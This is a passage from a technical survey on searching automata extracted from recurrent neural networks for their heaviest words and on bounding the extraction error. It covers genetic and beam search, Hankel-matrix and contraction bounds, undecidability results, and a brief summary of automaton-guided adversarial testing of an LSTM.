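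These results also come from much smaller search spaces than the one in the main experiments. The table shows the number of words under each length limit and the share of them that 180,000 words would make up.

| Symbols | Limit in the exhaustive test | Words | Share examined | Words up to length 20 | Share examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 3.6 × 10⁸ | 1 in 2,000 | 1.5 × 10¹² | 1 in 8 million |
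| 6 | 11 | 4.4 × 10⁸ | 1 in 2,400 | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1 in 24 billion |
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1 in 6,200 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 1 in 6 × 10¹⁴ |

A low share isn't a flaw in itself, because a heuristic is meant to skip most words. However, success on five of nine automata in the smaller spaces is weak evidence about the larger space, which is 100 billion times the size for an alphabet of ten symbols. The search error at length 20 could be smaller than 7%, if many different long words reach a high weight, or considerably larger. It could be measured for the automata with four symbols, because combining prefixes and suffixes of length ten makes an exact search up to length 20 feasible.

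The genetic algorithm is hardly needed in the spaces where its accuracy is known, because exhaustive search is fast enough there. It is useful only at longer word lengths, where nobody has measured its accuracy. For a six-state automaton, an exhaustive search that extends each prefix by one symbol at a time needs about 42 multiplications per word, or about 5 × 10¹⁰ for all 1.1 billion words up to length 9. These take between a few seconds and a few minutes in floating-point arithmetic.

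### Stuck on the wrong hill

Gutiérrez and colleagues attribute the failures to local maxima that lie far from the true maximum. A local maximum is a word that no small change makes heavier. If the heaviest word differs from it in many positions, the search has to pass through much lighter words to reach the heaviest one, and selection removes those lighter words.

The two-coin automaton has this problem on words of length 20 if its start vector is (0.48, 0.52) instead of (1/2, 1/2). The heaviest word consists of twenty b's and weighs 0.063. Twenty a's weigh 0.058, about 8% less. Changing one of those a's to a b cuts the weight to 0.0065, and a word with ten of each weighs less than a billionth of the maximum. A population that fills up with a's early on is therefore very unlikely to reach the maximum. Crossover can only rearrange the symbols that are present, so mutation would have to supply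 the b's, and every child with a few b's ranks near the bottom.

The usual remedy is to run the algorithm several times and keep the best result. If each run finds the maximum with probability 0.1, thirty independent runs will all miss it about 4% of the time. For a new automaton, however, this probability is unknown. On four of the nine test automata, it was low enough that every run failed. Agreement between runs does not prove success either, since they may all have converged on the same local maximum.

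### The parentheses task

The case study applies the search to the combined automaton from the parentheses task, which gives each word the weight A(w) − B(w), with A the extracted automaton and B the specification. For each symbol x, it has the matrix

M(x) = [ M_A(x) 0 ; 0 M_B(x) ],

with the two original matrices on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its start vector is (α_A, −α_B) and its final vector is (β_A, β_B). The search runs once on this automaton and once with A and B swapped, and the larger of the two results is the largest departure found in either direction.

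The word 777999(), one of the worst the search reported, should score 1/2. The largest departure found was 0.0141, which would be an error of about 3% for this word. The digits should not affect the score, but the word has six of them before a single pair of parentheses, which suggests that they cause the departure. If they do, a designer could add training examples with long runs of digits. A good next step would be to test a few similar words with more digits. If any of them departs by more than 0.0141, the search missed the maximum.

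That would not be surprising, because at 1,500 words per second, a two-minute run examines only one in 2 × 10¹⁶ of the words up to length 20. The exhaustive tests also did not include this automaton, so there is no exact result for comparison.

### What a heavy word proves

A word w with weight A(w) proves that the automaton's maximum is at least A(w), regardless of how the word was found. Anyone can check this lower bound by multiplying the matrices. Running the search longer can raise the bound but cannot invalidate it.

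If the designer of the parentheses network had set a tolerance of 0.01, the departure of 0.0141 would prove that the extracted automaton violates it. With a tolerance of 0.02, the same run would be inconclusive. No reported word has a departure above 0.02, but the search examined only a tiny part of the space and doesn't rule out a larger departure elsewhere. Certifying the tolerance would require an upper bound below 0.02, and the two-vector bound for this automaton is about 0.75 at best. The search also doesn't show whether the network itself departs from its specification by these amounts, because it never runs the network.

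Because of this asymmetry, the genetic algorithm is reasonable for finding faults but unsuitable for a safety case. It is also useful within an exact search, because finding a heavy word early lets branch and bound discard more prefixes.

### Searches that might do better

Gutiérrez and colleagues compared their genetic algorithm only with random and exhaustive search. They did not test the methods most likely to compete with it at length 20, some of which make better use of the automaton. Apart from storing products, the genetic algorithm uses the automaton only as a fast black box that turns words into numbers.

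Hill climbing starts from a random word, changes one symbol at a time as long as this raises the weight, and then restarts from another word. The automaton's matrices make these changes unusually fast to evaluate. The search stores the state vector after every prefix and the corresponding vector for every suffix, computed backwards from the final vector. It can then compute the weight after replacing one symbol from a single matrix and two stored vectors. With ten symbols and words of length 20, there are 180 possible one-symbol replacements. In a six-state automaton, weighing all of them takes about as many multiplications as weighing twelve words from scratch. Each climb still ends at a local maximum, but the saved computation allows many restarts.

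**Beam search** builds words from left to right and keeps only a fixed number of prefixes at each length. Some evidence of how well it performs comes from a related problem, computing the joint spectral radius, which is the fastest rate at which products of matrices from a given set can grow. The method in *Improved invariant polytope algorithm and applications* (Mejstrik, 2018) extends products one matrix at a time, drops those that have grown too slowly, and keeps the N largest and N smallest of the rest. The work grows in proportion to N, the number of matrices and the maximum length. The method found a fastest-growing product in nearly all the numerical tests, while a genetic algorithm mostly failed on one of the matrix families.

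Keeping only the largest products "performs very badly", according to Mejstrik. Keeping a random selection worked about as well as keeping both the largest and the smallest, though sometimes worse. Greedy choices are risky with signed weights because a negative weight can turn the lightest prefix into the heaviest word. A beam search for extracted automata would probably need to keep a similar mixture of prefixes.

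Mejstrik notes that beam search gives only lower bounds as it stands, but could also give upper bounds if it kept track of the products it dismissed. For a weighted automaton, bounding the continuations of every dropped prefix would give a certified interval for the maximum, as in branch and bound. The interval might be wide, but the genetic algorithm doesn't provide one.

Exact methods are the most conspicuous omission for L(10,6), where the genetic algorithm did worst. Wu and He's algorithm took only seconds on problems with five states and ten matrices. Six states would take longer, partly because for six or more states their program solves a linear program for every point instead of using a ready-made convex-hull routine. But even their eight-state problems, with two matrices, took only about a minute. An exact answer for a six-state automaton at length 20 may therefore take little more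 time than the genetic algorithm's approximate one. The test automata and the code are public, so checking this would take little work.

### Other searches guided by an extracted automaton

Nobody seems to have used the genetic algorithm since. Other researchers have used extracted automata to look for inputs on which a network fails, but they search for something other than the highest weight.

Ma, Du and colleagues (2022) look for adversarial sequences, which are slightly altered inputs that a network misclassifies, in *Efficient Adversarial Sequence Generation for RNN with Symbolic Weighted Finite Automata*. The inputs are real-valued time series, so the method first divides the range of values into blocks and treats each block as a symbol. It then computes the transition weights by counting steps in the training data, as Zhang and colleagues' method does.

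A transition that never occurred in the training data has weight zero. If a sequence uses only such transitions at some step, the automaton's whole state vector becomes zero, which means that the sequence has left the territory the automaton knows. Ma and colleagues observed that these sequences are more likely to be adversarial. Their search therefore works as follows:

1. Run the automaton on an input and find the points where the state vector becomes zero.
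2. Move the values at those points by one, two or three blocks, preferably towards blocks that contain little training data.
3. Keep the altered sequence if the automaton's state vector becomes zero on it.
4. Draw actual numbers at random from the blocks of the sequences kept.

The main test used 30,000 simulated car trajectories, which an LSTM had to classify as turning left, turning right or going straight. The LSTM classified 97% of the test data correctly, and the automaton 79%. Ma and colleagues compared their search with three standard attacks, of which NewtonFool was the strongest at small changes.

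| Size of change (units) | Automaton-guided: success | NewtonFool: success | Automaton-guided: time (s) | NewtonFool: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 11.3% | 39.9 | 42.3 |
| 2 | 34.4% | 17.7% | 20.4 | 26.9 |
| 3 | 53.7% | 25.2% | 18.6 | 26.7 |

The automaton-guided search has success rates about twice as high, although the comparison may not be entirely even. One unit is 0.006 for two of the standard attacks and 0.01 for NewtonFool, but for the automaton-guided search it depends on the width of the blocks. The reported times also exclude the seven minutes needed to extract the automaton, on the grounds that this time becomes negligible when generating many sequences.

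The automaton wasn't much faster than the network here, taking 3.2 seconds for the whole dataset against 5.0. It mainly helped by showing where to alter the input. Unlike weight maximisation, this approach doesn't rely on the automaton's weights being accurate, because it exploits the places where the automaton has no information. But it doesn't define a worst case, since each sequence is only counted as a successful attack or a failed one, and a failed search again proves nothing about the sequences it did not try.

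*DeepCruiser* (2018) describes a tool that tests recurrent networks for speech recognition, using a search that rewards new behaviour. An abstract model of the network's states and transitions is used to measure how much of the network's behaviour the tests have covered. The tool takes an input from a queue, applies a random transformation and runs the network on the result. If the network fails, the tool records the failure. If it doesn't, but the new input reaches states or transitions that earlier tests missed, the tool adds that input to the queue for further transformation.

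A search that gives no reward to inputs resembling earlier ones is less likely to get stuck around one local maximum, but it doesn't favour inputs with more extreme outputs. A genetic algorithm could rank words by both their weight and their distance from the rest of the population. This might help on automata like L(10,6), where the high-weight words lie far apart.

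## Why a small average extraction error does not bound the error on the worst word

Carrying a result over from the automaton to the network requires a limit e on the extraction error that holds for every word. In the parentheses task, Gutiérrez and colleagues found that the automaton scores words slightly below the specification, and concluded that the network does too. They justify this step in a footnote, claiming that the mean squared error of the extraction bounds the maximum error between automaton and network. Such a bound exists, but it is far too loose to support their conclusion.

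### From the average to the maximum

Let N be the number of words of length 1 to k, and let m be the average of (R(w) − A(w))² over all of them. No single squared error can exceed the sum of them all, which is N·m. Therefore

max |R(w) − A(w)| ≤ √(N·m).

With twelve symbols, the number of words of up to 20 symbols, N, is about 4.2 × 10²¹. Okudono and colleagues measured a mean squared error, m, of 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ with M = 5 on networks trained on random automata. They give no such figure for a parentheses network. With these values, the bound √(Nm) on the error for any one word is about 1.4 billion, although the network's target values lie between 0 and 1. With four symbols and ten-state original automata, there are far fewer words and the measured error was 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, but the bound is still about 19,000. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05 on every word with twelve symbols, m would have to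 be below 6 × 10⁻²⁵.

Adding one separate state to an automaton that matches the network perfectly can produce an error of this kind. The new state has start and final weight 1, and its only transition reads the digit 7 and returns to the same state with weight 2.8. This changes the weights of only the twenty words made entirely of 7s. The weight of the word with twenty 7s increases by 2.8²⁰, or about 880 million, but the mean squared error over all words is only 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, half the measured figure.

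The mean squared error m limits the number of words with large errors. By Chebyshev's inequality, the share of words with an error of at least t is at most m/t². With m at 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, at most 18% of words have an error of 0.05 or more, and at most 0.18% have an error of 0.5 or more. The second bound may be good enough for a user who draws words at random, but for a worst-case search it still allows up to about 7 × 10¹⁸ words with errors of 0.5 or more.

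The measured error is also an average over only a sample of words, which Okudono and colleagues drew from the same distribution as the training words. If the sample had 1,000 words, the size of the test set in their parentheses task, one word could have an error of 0.66 without pushing the mean squared error above 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. Words outside the sample could have any error at all. Standard methods for estimating an average from a sample need a limit on how large a single value can be, since one enormous unseen value can dominate the average, but here the average was supposed to supply that limit.

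### What a random sample can rule out

One could count mismatches instead of averaging the error, where a mismatch is a word on which the network and the automaton differ by 0.05 or more. Suppose at least 0.1% of all words are mismatches. The chance that n words drawn at random include none of them is at most 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 1% at n = 4,603. So if 4,603 random words include no mismatch, we can conclude with 99% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of all words are mismatches. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) contains a theorem of this type for networks that accept or reject words.

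The test needs few words, and their number doesn't depend on N. As with random search for the heaviest word, though, the guarantee concerns only a share of the words. With twelve symbols and a length limit of 20, 0.1% is still about 4 × 10¹⁸ words, and the test doesn't limit how large the errors on them are. A larger sample doesn't solve this, because pushing the permitted share below a single word would require drawing about 4.6 times as many words as there are, which is more work than trying each word once.

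The guarantee also depends on how the words are drawn. If every word is equally likely, about 92% of the sample has length 20, and words of up to 17 symbols make up less than 0.06%. All of these shorter words could be mismatches without contradicting the guarantee. Gutiérrez and colleagues' random search picks a length first and then the symbols, so it draws short words more often. Under that distribution, however, 0.1% of the probability can cover 2% of the words of length 20, or about 8 × 10¹⁹ words.

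Sampling can replace the exact equivalence query in a learning loop, as in *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015), which takes its sample sizes from Angluin. The loop asks many such queries, and each one could wrongly pass a bad automaton, so the samples have to grow. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, use the following size for the i-th query:

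n(i) = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2).

Here ε is the permitted share of mismatches and δ is the permitted chance of a wrong verdict. The i-th query returns a wrong verdict with probability at most δ/2ⁱ, and these probabilities add up to at most δ. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the first query needs about 5,300 samples and the tenth about 11,500.

This reasoning requires independent draws from a fixed distribution. Da Silva and Yovine make this point about one check in their tool, which extracts grammars from transformers and other networks. While the learner runs, the tool records any badly nested sequence that the network accepts. One such sequence proves that no grammar of the intended kind describes the network. Finding none is weaker evidence and does not bound how often such sequences occur, because the course of learning determines which sequences the tool tries.

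The same objection applies to the extraction procedure of Okudono and colleagues. Its search for counterexamples chooses each word based on earlier ones, so a verdict of "equivalent" doesn't even establish the 0.1% guarantee. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav similarly warn in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* that their own loop can converge even though the network and the automaton are not equivalent.

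### The search favours overestimates

So far the worst extraction error might seem a remote danger, confined to a few words that nobody will ever meet. A worst-case search, however, does not pick its word at random. Let v be the automaton's heaviest word and u the word on which the network's output is highest. Then A(v) ≥ A(u) and R(v) ≤ R(u), and subtracting gives

A(v) − R(v) ≥ A(u) − R(u).

The automaton therefore overestimates the network at least as much on v as on u, or on any other word where the network's output is at least as high as on v. Auction theorists call this effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the value of the prize.

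For a rough estimate of the overestimate's size, suppose that the network outputs 0.8 on each of a million words, and that the extraction errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.021, the square root of the measured 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. The heaviest of the million words will then weigh about 0.90 on average, an overestimate nearly five times the typical error. With 4.2 × 10²¹ words, it will weigh about 1.00. These numbers are only an illustration, because words share the same matrices and so real extraction errors are not independent. They suggest that a better search makes the problem worse, because it is also better at finding overestimates.

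Gutiérrez and colleagues found signs of this in their experiments. The random automata behind their test networks gave every word of up to 20 symbols a value between 0 and 1. But in four of the twelve extracted automata, the genetic algorithm found words with weights above 1, with maxima of 1.03, 1.04, 1.07 and 1.17. Random search, the weaker method, found such words in only two of the four and reached at most 1.04. In the automaton with the weight of 1.17, the exact maximum over words of up to 11 symbols is 0.99, so only words longer than that exceed 1.

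On the word that weighs 1.17, the extracted automaton is at least 0.17 above the value the network was trained to produce. This gap may combine the network's error against its target with the automaton's error against the network, and at least one of these must be 0.085 or more. Gutiérrez and colleagues don't report the network's output on this word, so the paper doesn't show which. The search has found a fault in the network if the network's error is the large one, and a word on which the automaton is wrong by more than the tolerance of 0.05 if the extraction error is. If the network's output layer cannot produce values above 1, as is true of some common designs, the extraction error on this word is at least 0.17.

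### Whose error is 0.0141?

On the parentheses task, the largest departure the search found was an undershoot of 0.0141. For a word that should score 0.5, such as 779999(), an undershoot of that size means that the automaton gives about 0.486.

Gutiérrez and colleagues trained the network as Okudono and colleagues describe, but don't give the error tolerance they used for the extraction. If it was 0.05, as in all of Okudono and colleagues' experiments, the network's output on this word could be between 0.436 and 0.536, even if the extraction checked the word. The network might be exactly right or too low by 0.064. If the extraction never checked the word, there is no limit in either direction.

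So 0.0141 is the automaton's departure, not the network's. Gutiérrez and colleagues suggest that a designer with a tolerance below 0.013 would need to revisit the network's training. That doesn't follow, because the network might already meet the tolerance and not need retraining. A designer with a tolerance of 0.02 faces the opposite risk, since they might be reassured by the automaton's small departure while the network's own departure is three times the limit.

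### Measuring the worst extraction error

Measuring the worst-case extraction error e directly means finding the word on which the network and the automaton differ most, which is another worst-case search over a recurrent network. This combined network runs the original network and the automaton side by side on the same word. Its hidden state consists of the network's vector h and the automaton's vector x, its output is |o(h) − x·β|, and its maximum output is e. One could extract a second automaton from the combined network and search that instead, but the second extraction would have its own unknown error.

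Searching for the worst-case extraction error is, in general, no easier than searching for the network's maximum output. If the network's outputs are never negative, the automaton that gives every word weight 0 has a worst-case error equal to that maximum. A method that could measure the worst-case error of any automaton would therefore find the network's maximum directly, making extraction unnecessary.

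Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, analyzed how hard the comparison is for language models. They consider the same ReLU networks as Chen and colleagues. They first show that no algorithm can decide, for every such network and every probabilistic automaton, whether the two agree on all words.

The proof needs only one symbol, a, and an automaton with one state that stops with probability 1/2 at each step, so that n copies of a have weight 2^(−(n+1)). As in the undecidability proof by Chen and colleagues, the network simulates a computer program. While the program runs, the network gives "another a" and "stop" equal probability, as the automaton does. If the program halts, the network's prediction changes. The two therefore agree on every word exactly when the program runs forever, and no algorithm can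 decide whether it does. So no algorithm can compute any distance between such networks and automata, because a distance is zero exactly when the two agree on every word.

Limiting the words to length m makes the equivalence question decidable but EXP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. Marzouk's (2020) master's thesis, *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, which gives a fuller version of the proofs, specifies that the length bound is written in binary, so a bound with thirty binary digits can require about a billion steps of the network. The result therefore doesn't show that the question is hard in practice for words of up to 20 symbols.

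If the network is consistent, an algorithm can decide whether the two models approximately agree, meaning that no word has a difference greater than a given c > 0. It uses the same enumeration as for the heaviest word of a consistent network, and stops once the totals of both models have reached 1 − c. *Recurrent Neural Language Models and Weighted Automata*, a later talk by Marzouk and de la Higuera (2021), states that exact equivalence is undecidable for consistent networks too.

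With a limit on word length, it is NP-hard to decide whether the network and the automaton differ by more than c in the probability they assign to some word. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove this by reduction from 3-SAT, using a network whose output does not depend on its hidden state, so that a word's probability depends only on its length. The automaton has two chains of states for each clause. On words with one letter per variable, the difference between the two models is proportional to the number of clauses the word satisfies, and no other word has a larger difference than the maximum among these. If c is set just below the difference for a word that satisfies every clause, some word exceeds c exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Because the network needs no memory, the proof also applies to LSTMs and to networks that store their numbers with very few bits.

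However, the differences in this proof are tiny. With 20 variables and a stopping probability of 0.2 at each step, the largest possible difference is about 7 × 10⁻⁹. At a threshold such as 0.05, the question is easy for language models, because a pruning search like that of de la Higuera and Oncina needs to keep at most 20 prefixes of each length for each model.

That shortcut isn't available for networks that output a plain score, and for them even very large errors can be hard to find. The ReLU network that counts satisfied clauses can be adapted to output 1 on words that satisfy every clause of a formula and 0 on all others. An automaton that gives every word weight 0 then has a worst-case extraction error of 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it isn't, so telling a perfect extraction from one that is off by 1 on some word is NP-hard. If the formula has 20 variables and one satisfying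 assignment, the mean squared error over all words of up to 20 letters is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, roughly a thousandth of what Okudono and colleagues measured.

Marzouk and de la Higuera observed in 2020 that the method of Okudono and colleagues had no theoretical guarantees. In their 2021 talk, they listed extraction algorithms with such guarantees first among their open questions.

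## Extraction methods that bound the error on every word

Proving that the extraction error is at most e on every word requires an assumption about the network. Existing proofs assume that the network is linear, that it has few possible states, that its outputs shrink fast enough on long words, that running it on every word is feasible, or that the effect of old symbols on it fades at a known rate.

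### Networks that already are automata

In a second-order recurrent network, each entry of the next hidden vector starts as a weighted sum of products, each of one input entry and one entry of the current hidden vector. An activation function, usually nonlinear, then transforms the sum. Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2018), in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, studied these networks without the activation function. They encode each symbol as a vector with a 1 in that symbol's position and 0 elsewhere. Reading a symbol x then selects a matrix M(x) and multiplies the hidden vector by it, exactly as a weighted automaton does. A linear second-order network with n hidden units therefore computes the same function as some weighted automaton with n states, and vice versa.

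When a network's activation functions are linear, extraction means copying its matrices, and the error is zero on words of every length. Practical networks have nonlinear activation functions, so they don't meet this assumption. Even with an exact copy, finding the heaviest word remains NP-hard, because every weighted automaton is also a linear network of this kind, including the automata that count satisfied clauses.

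The more common first-order network adds the input to the hidden vector instead of multiplying the two. If it is linear, its output is a constant for each word length plus one term per position that depends only on the symbol in that position. The heaviest word of a given length therefore has, in every position, the symbol with the largest term. The search is hard for second-order networks because one symbol can change the effect of all the others.

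Nonlinear networks also have an exact automaton, because computers store numbers with finite precision. A network that keeps d numbers of b bits each has at most 2^(bd) hidden vectors. The automaton is deterministic and has one state for each vector. Every transition has weight 1, and each state's final weight is the network's output at that vector. A network with ten hidden units of two bits each would need about a million states, which dynamic programming can handle easily. But the two-layer LSTMs that Okudono and colleagues tested keep 200 numbers, which at 32 bits each allow more than 10¹⁹²⁶ vectors. The search needs only the vectors reached by words of length at most k, but if different words rarely reach the same vector, listing them takes as long as exhaustive search.

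This construction replaces a small automaton that is hard to search with a large one that is easy to search. The two-coin automaton has no deterministic equivalent, but for words of up to 20 symbols, a deterministic automaton can count the a's and b's, using 231 states instead of two. The increase is much larger for the clause automata, because a deterministic version has to track which clauses the word has satisfied so far. With 50 variables and 200 clauses, there could be up to 10¹⁵ combinations to track, compared with 20,200 states in the original.

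### Bounding the error through the Hankel matrix

Subtract the automaton's Hankel matrix from the network's and call the result D. Its entry for prefix p and suffix s is R(ps) − A(ps), so the error on every word appears somewhere in D. The spectral norm ‖D‖ is the largest factor by which D can lengthen a vector, and no entry of a matrix can be larger than its spectral norm. Therefore

|R(w) − A(w)| ≤ ‖D‖ for every word w.

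The aim is then to find the k-state automaton that minimizes ‖D‖. Suppose first that the original is an automaton whose Hankel matrix has singular values σ₀ ≥ σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. No matrix of rank k can be closer to this Hankel matrix than σₖ. Keeping the k largest terms of the singular value decomposition achieves this distance, but the result is usually not a Hankel matrix.

*Optimal Approximate Minimization of One-Letter Weighted Finite Automata* (Lacroce, Balle and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a table whose rows are (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2). If the only symbol is a, the word aa appears three times in this table, each time with the value 3. Keeping two of the three layers gives the rows (1, 2, 3), (2.5, 2, 1.5) and (2.5, 2, 1.5), where aa has the values 3, 2 and 2.5. No automaton can produce this second table, because an automaton gives each word a single weight.

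For alphabets with one symbol, a theorem that Adamyan, Arov and Krein published in 1971 solves the problem by showing that some Hankel matrix of rank k also lies at distance σₖ. Lacroce and colleagues turned the theorem's proof into an algorithm that finds the best k-state automaton in time proportional to the cube of the original number of states. The algorithm requires the transition matrix to have a spectral radius below 1, which makes the weights of words approach zero as the words get longer.

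One of their examples is a two-state automaton that gives a word of n a's the weight ¾ · 2⁻ⁿ if n is even and 0 if n is odd. Its singular values are 0.8 and 0.2, so the best one-state automaton is guaranteed to err by at most 0.2 on every word. That automaton gives the empty word weight 0.8 and every other word weight 0. Its largest error is 0.1875, on aa, so the bound is nearly tight.

Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau (2021), in *Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling*, apply the same theory to a neural network that they treat as a black box. The network must be a language model with a single symbol, so that its outputs are probabilities that add up to 1. The method runs the network on all words up to length n, replaces the rest of the Hankel matrix with zeros, and finds the best k-state automaton for the result. If t is the total probability of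 the longer words, then

σₖ ≤ ‖D‖ ≤ σₖ + 2t,

where σₖ belongs to the network's own, infinite Hankel matrix. The user can compute t by subtracting the observed probabilities from 1. If the words up to length n have a total probability of 0.99, the automaton's error is within 0.02 of the best possible.

This guarantee applies to a network and covers words of every length, but it is of little use for a worst-case search. With a one-symbol alphabet, there are only 20 words of length 1 to 20, so a search can run the network on all of them.

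### Larger alphabets

The theorem of Adamyan, Arov and Krein relies on Fourier analysis, which works for one symbol because only the length of a word matters. With two symbols, ab and ba are different words, so the argument fails. Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau (2022), in *Towards an AAK Theory Approach to Approximate Minimization in the Multi-Letter Case*, restated the problem with variables whose order of multiplication matters. A 2003 theorem by Gelu Popescu guarantees that a best approximation exists in this setting, but its proof doesn't show how to construct one. In 2023, Lacroce and colleagues still called the extension to larger alphabets the most pressing direction for future work, and no solution seems to have appeared since.

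A weaker method works for any alphabet. Balle, Panangaden and Precup (2017), in *Singular value automata and approximate minimization*, rewrite an automaton so that each state corresponds to one singular value, then delete the states with the smallest values. This bounds the sum of the squared errors over all words, but the result isn't the best possible automaton of its size. Because the method starts from an automaton, it can shrink one already extracted from a network but can't bound the extracted automaton's distance from the network.

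Even a complete solution for larger alphabets would not help with most networks that output a score. The column of D for the empty suffix lists the error on every word once, and no column can be longer than the spectral norm. This gives

Σ (R(w) − A(w))² ≤ ‖D‖²,

with the sum over all words. So ‖D‖ can never be smaller than √(Nm), the bound that follows from the mean squared error and that was already far too loose. For a language model ‖D‖ can still be small, because the model gives almost all words tiny probabilities anyway. A network that scores words between 0 and 1 would need an almost perfect extraction. If there is no length limit, ‖D‖ may even be infinite. Balle and colleagues proved that the Hankel matrix of an automaton has a finite norm exactly when the squares of its weights have a finite sum.

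For language models, random sampling can also bound the error on every word, with much less computation. In a sample of 4,239 words drawn from the model, the observed frequencies are, with 99% confidence, within 0.05 of the model's probabilities for all words at once, including those that never occurred. This follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, and the number of samples does not depend on the alphabet or the length of the words. No such method exists for plain scores, because sampling one word gives no information about the scores of the others.

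### A bound that requires running every word

Agarwal and colleagues state a bound that applies to any recurrent network, including one that outputs plain scores. Their method chooses a length θ and uses all words up to that length both as prefixes and as suffixes. It runs the network on every combination and extracts an r-state automaton from the resulting Hankel table by the usual spectral recipe. Let η be the spectral norm of what the truncation to rank r discards. For every word w of length at most θ, their theorem gives

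|R(w) − A(w)| ≤ C · η,

where C grows polynomially with θ, the size of the alphabet and r.

The table contains the network's output on every word up to length 2θ, and computing the transition matrices requires one symbol more. With four symbols and θ = 20, the network must run on about 6 × 10²⁴ words to bound the error on 1.5 × 10¹² of them. With those outputs, one could find the network's heaviest word by looking it up in the table, and the exact worst-case extraction error by comparing the automaton with the network on each word, without using the theorem. Agarwal and colleagues recognise that the exponential growth in the number of words is a fundamental obstacle and suggest sampling or sketching the table instead, but it is unclear whether the bound would still hold.

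The constant C is also doubtful. The formula for the transition matrices divides by the singular values that the automaton keeps. Dividing by a very small one can magnify an error, and this can happen again with each symbol. The stated constant doesn't depend on these singular values, and the paper only sketches the proof, so the theorem probably needs an extra condition.

The same paper extends the method to transformers with a single attention layer. Attention computes a weighted average over all the symbols read so far, with weights that depend on the last symbol. A recurrent network can compute this average by keeping running totals, but the paper's construction requires the last symbol at the start. A network that reads from left to right would therefore need separate totals for each possible last symbol. This doesn't affect the extraction, which only needs the transformer's outputs.

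### Networks that forget

A more practical assumption is that the network gradually forgets. Suppose there is a number c below 1 such that reading the same symbol always brings two hidden vectors closer together by at least that factor:

‖g(h, x) − g(h′, x)‖ ≤ c · ‖h − h′‖.

Such a network is contractive. Here the distance between two vectors is the largest difference in any coordinate. For a simple network that computes tanh(Wh + Ux + b) at each step, the weights alone can be enough to prove contraction. If the largest sum of absolute values in any row of W is below 1, that sum is a valid c.

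To extract an automaton, divide the space of hidden vectors into a grid of cells and make each cell a state. After each symbol, move the vector to the centre of its cell, which changes it by at most r. An error of E in the hidden vector becomes at most cE + r after the next symbol, so it can never exceed

r + cr + c²r + … = r/(1 − c).

With c = 0.9 and r = 0.01, this limit is 0.1. If the output changes by at most L times the change in the hidden vector, the extraction error e is at most L · r/(1 − c) on words of every length. Control theorists use similar finite abstractions for incrementally stable systems.

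The resulting automaton is deterministic and all its transitions have weight 1, so a search only has to find the cells reachable from the start and take the highest final weight among them. A single pass through the cells does this, even with no limit on word length. The undecidability results for general automata therefore don't apply, and the network's maximum over all words lies within e of that highest weight.

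The drawback is that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of hidden units. If the entries of the hidden vector lie between −1 and 1, a grid with r = 0.01 has 100 cells per coordinate, which gives 10,000 cells for two hidden units and 10¹⁰⁰ for fifty. Many cells may be unreachable, but this is not guaranteed in advance.

Strong contraction allows a simpler method that doesn't depend on the number of hidden units. Two hidden vectors with entries between −1 and 1 are at most 2 apart, so after both have read the same m symbols, they are at most 2cᵐ apart. The network's output on a long word is therefore within 2Lcᵐ of its output on the last m symbols alone. Running the network on every word up to length m then gives its maximum over words of any length to within 2Lcᵐ. The table shows how many words this takes when 2cᵐ must be at most 0.1.

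| Contraction factor c | Length m | Words, 4 symbols | Words, 12 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 85 | 1,885 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1,365 | 271,453 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 349,525 | 5.6 × 10⁹ |
| 0.9 | 29 | 3.8 × 10¹⁷ | 2.2 × 10³¹ |

For c = 0.5, this is a quick calculation even for a network with thousands of hidden units, and it needs no automaton. For c = 0.9, the method is useless at a length limit of 20, because it would have to run words longer than the limit. The grid is then the better choice, but only for networks with very few hidden units.

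Contraction also limits what information a network can retain, as the parentheses task shows. A word made of an opening parenthesis, 18 digits and a closing parenthesis should score 1/2, but the same word with a digit in place of the opening parenthesis should score 0. The two words share their last 19 symbols, so their hidden vectors end up at most 2c¹⁹ apart, and the output function has to turn that gap into a score difference of 1/2. With c = 0.9, this requires L to be at least 1.85, which raises the grid's error bound from 0.1 to about 0.19. With c = 0.5, L must be at least 131,072, and limiting the error to 0.1 would then require keeping the last 22 symbols, though the word has only 20. If the run of digits can be arbitrarily long, no contractive network with a fixed L can solve the task.

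Contraction therefore suits networks whose score depends mainly on recent symbols, such as a detector that looks for short suspicious sequences of system calls. Ordinary training doesn't enforce contraction, so a designer would have to build it in, which might reduce the network's accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues reject a similar restriction for transformers. They argue that such limits become more pessimistic with every layer and prevent attention from picking out individual symbols sharply, which algorithmic tasks require.

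## Testing automaton results on the network, and verifying the network directly

If the network reproduces a failure found on an automaton, the failure is confirmed without a bound on the extraction error. The networks that Okudono and colleagues tested took about 30 milliseconds per word, so running them on the thousand heaviest words of an automaton would take about half a minute. To rule out failures, which replaying words can't do, some researchers compute bounds directly from the network's weights, without extracting an automaton.

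### Replaying a word

In the coin example, replaying aa exposes a false alarm, because the automaton gives it 0.41 but the network outputs 0.36, below the alarm level of 0.4. The replay also reveals an extraction error of 0.05, which is large enough for the extraction procedure to accept aa as a counterexample. If the next automaton gives aa its correct value and leaves the other weights unchanged, the search returns bb, and the network raises the alarm on it.

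A worst-case search can thus supply counterexamples for the extraction. It is good at finding words that the automaton overestimates, but not words that it underestimates. If the automaton had given bb a weight of 0.1, the search would not have returned it.

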